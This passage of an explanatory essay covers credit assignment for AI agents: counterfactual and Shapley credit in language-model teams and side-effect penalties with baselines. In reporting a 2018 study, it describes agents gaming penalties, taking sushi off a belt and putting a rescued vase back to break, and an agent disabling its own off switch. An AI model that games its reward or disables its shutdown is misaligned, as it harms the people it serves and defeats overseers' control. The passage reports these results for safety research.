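In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a similar method to train pairs of language models on mathematics problems. One model, the Thinker, writes out its reasoning, and the other, the Solver, reads it and answers. The Thinker's basic credit is the score of that answer minus the score when the Solver answers alone. The Thinker therefore gets a basic credit of 0 for helping the Solver to a right answer it would have reached alone. The same method doesn't work for the Solver, because without it there would be no answer. Its reward instead combines the team's score with its score when working alone.

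On a test called MATH500, all four models in the main comparison scored 1 to 2.2 percentage points higher with this credit than with a shared reward. On AMC23, a much smaller test, three models gained 10 to 15 points and the fourth lost 12.5. With a different training method, another model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 87.0 to 84.4 per cent. Li and colleagues report single runs, and their method used more computation than the shared reward, so the smaller gains are weak evidence.

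The Solver was also a good backup for the Thinker. When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker's reasoning after training, accuracy on MATH500 fell by only 1.4 to 4.6 points. The main training method samples several attempts at each problem and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. If the Thinker's credit is 0 in every attempt, none beats the average, and the Thinker learns nothing from that problem.

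*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) objects to removing an agent at all, because this changes what later agents read. A Solver that has learned to work from another agent's reasoning may do badly without any, even if the reasoning it usually gets doesn't help. The resulting error is the same for every message the removed agent might have written, so it doesn't change which message looks best. But it distorts comparisons between agents, and more data doesn't remove it.

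Chen and colleagues instead replace one message with another that the same agent might have written. They then let the rest of the team continue to the end several times and compare the final scores. Later agents can respond, so one that corrects a bad message acts as a backup, like the standby pump. The method requires a record of everything the later agents read.

To check the method, they compared its rankings of messages with rankings based on 16 fresh runs per message. The method used four runs per message, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with the 16-run rankings, close to the 0.73 between two sets of 16 runs. A model trained to predict each message's value reached only 0.29. They then trained a two-agent team five times with each of three methods. On MATH500, the team averaged 82.8 per cent with their method, 74.5 with one that gave every agent the same score, and 69.3 with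 one that relied on predicted values. On GSM8K, an easier test, their method and the shared score tied at 93.4 per cent.

The first agent's credit became very hard to measure in a long chain. Chen and colleagues divided the runs into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the first agent's messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents but 0.01 in a chain of ten. The noise roughly doubled, but the correlation fell mainly because the messages hardly differed in value. Later agents may have made up for weak messages, or the first agent's task may have left little room for mistakes. In either case, the first agent has almost nothing to learn from. The computation required is another obstacle. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, noted that it grows with the number and length of the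 messages, and found no other method in its collection that estimated counterfactual credit for single messages.

### Shapley credit for duplicated work

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which three agents all produce the same perfect answer, worth 14. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so each is credited with 0 under the difference measure, while the Shapley value gives each about 4.67. The paper leaves such duplicated work out of its main experiment, on the grounds that the results would mostly show the known weakness of removing one agent at a time.

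A Shapley share can still discourage duplication if copies add little to the total. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) applies this idea to a single model that makes several attempts at a problem. It proves that identical attempts split their joint value equally, under a measure of value that grows more slowly with each copy. For example, suppose m identical attempts are worth log(1 + m) together. One attempt is then worth 0.69, and four are worth 1.61, so each of the four gets 0.40, less than it would get if it had no copies. A difference reward would give each of the four only 0.22, the amount the total would fall if that attempt were removed.

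Some methods use the word "Shapley" loosely. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes its credit as based on Shapley values, but its formula for each worker is the score with the worker minus the score without it. Two workers that found the same fact would both get 0 from this part of the reward. They would still learn from the other parts, which are a shared reward for correct answers and a reward for using tools properly. Over four tests, this method averaged 32.56, compared with 30.81 for the best earlier method, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the difference term. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, divides the credit for a finding among the members who share it, and counts each wrong claim against the member who made it.

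In ordinary teams, the two kinds of credit often agree about which agents matter most. *Agents that Matter* (2026) ranked agents by Shapley value and by the effect of changing one agent at a time. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.82 when the change was to remove the agent and 0.63 when it was to replace the agent's model. But training also depends on the size of the credit. Two redundant agents can tie in both rankings even though the Shapley method credits each with half the value and the one-at-a-time method credits each with none.

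An agent may also stop contributing for reasons other than a difference reward. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) found "lazy agents" in teams of language models and traced the problem to how a common training method calculates its updates. The paper's remedy includes a Shapley-inspired measure of each agent's influence.

### Damage that would have happened anyway

Designers can also subtract a penalty for the difference an agent makes, to discourage side effects that the reward doesn't mention. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the state of the world after each act with a baseline state:

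Reward = reward for the task − β × deviation from the baseline

The number β sets the weight of the penalty for side effects. The measure of deviation, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, compared with the baseline. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so the penalty is large. Moving the vase is easy to undo, so the penalty is small or zero.

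Using the world's starting state as the baseline, the obvious choice, also penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who will eat it. With this baseline, the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt, because it would be penalized if the person ate the sushi, which can't be undone.

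Comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing solves this problem, but it removes the penalty for any damage that a backup would have caused anyway. Suppose the tank is cracked again and filling it floods the cellar. A program earns 2 for running the main pump, and the penalty for a flood is 20. If the standby is out of order, the program should leave the pump off, because running it earns 2 − 20 = −18. If the standby is ready, the cellar would have flooded anyway, so the program gets no penalty for running the main pump and keeps the 2.

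A do-nothing baseline can also reward the agent for undoing good work. In another simulated world, the agent's task was to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell off the end and broke. The agent removed the vase, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so saving it counted as a deviation from the baseline.

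Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend a stepwise baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had acted as it did until now and then done nothing at this step. The agent is penalized only once for saving the vase, at the step when it also gets its reward, and it gains nothing by putting the vase back.

But a stepwise baseline lets the agent avoid penalties in a new way. Suppose the standby is switched off, and the program can set it to start at ten o'clock if the main pump is off. At nine the program sets the standby, which doesn't yet affect the cellar. At ten it starts the main pump. If it had done nothing at ten, the standby would have started and flooded the cellar anyway, so the program isn't penalized at either step. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by also comparing what would happen later if the agent did nothing more. The program is then penalized for the flood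 at nine, when it makes the flood inevitable.

They tested these baselines with a simple learning program, averaging over 20 runs and scoring the desired behaviour as 1 and the undesired behaviour as 0. In the sushi world, relative reachability scored close to 1 with two of the baselines but 0 with the starting-state baseline, which was worse than the 0.8 scored by an agent with no penalty. In the vase world, the usual version of relative reachability, which also penalises changes that take time to undo, scored 0 with the do-nothing baseline but did well with the stepwise one. These worlds are tiny, and the program had a perfect simulation of what would happen if it did nothing.

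The do-nothing baseline also led the agent to disable its own off switch when the penalty counted only losses of reachability. If the agent had done nothing, it would have been switched off, so staying on kept more states within reach and didn't count as a loss. Penalising gains as well as losses prevented this, but it can also discourage the agent from making useful changes.

Even the stepwise baseline fails if doing nothing is dangerous. An agent driving on a winding road would crash if it stopped steering. It is therefore not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have ruined the car anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using "follow the road" as the baseline instead, but acknowledge that a suitable baseline is hard to define without knowing the task.

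None of these baselines deals with two agents when either would cause the harm without the other. Suppose two programs each receive a reward of 2 for running a pump, and either pump alone would flood the cellar. If both pumps run, neither program's act makes a difference to the flood, so neither receives the penalty of 20. Neither can gain by stopping, because it would lose the 2 and the cellar would still flood. Leaving both pumps off is also stable, and much better for the neighbour, but the penalty gives the programs no way to get there once both pumps are running.

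Splitting the penalty by Shapley value does solve this problem. If both pumps run, each program is penalized 10 and ends up with −8, so it should stop. If only one runs, its program is penalized the full 20 and should also stop. Both programs therefore leave their pumps off, whereas sharing the credit for a full tank made both controllers run their pumps when one was enough.
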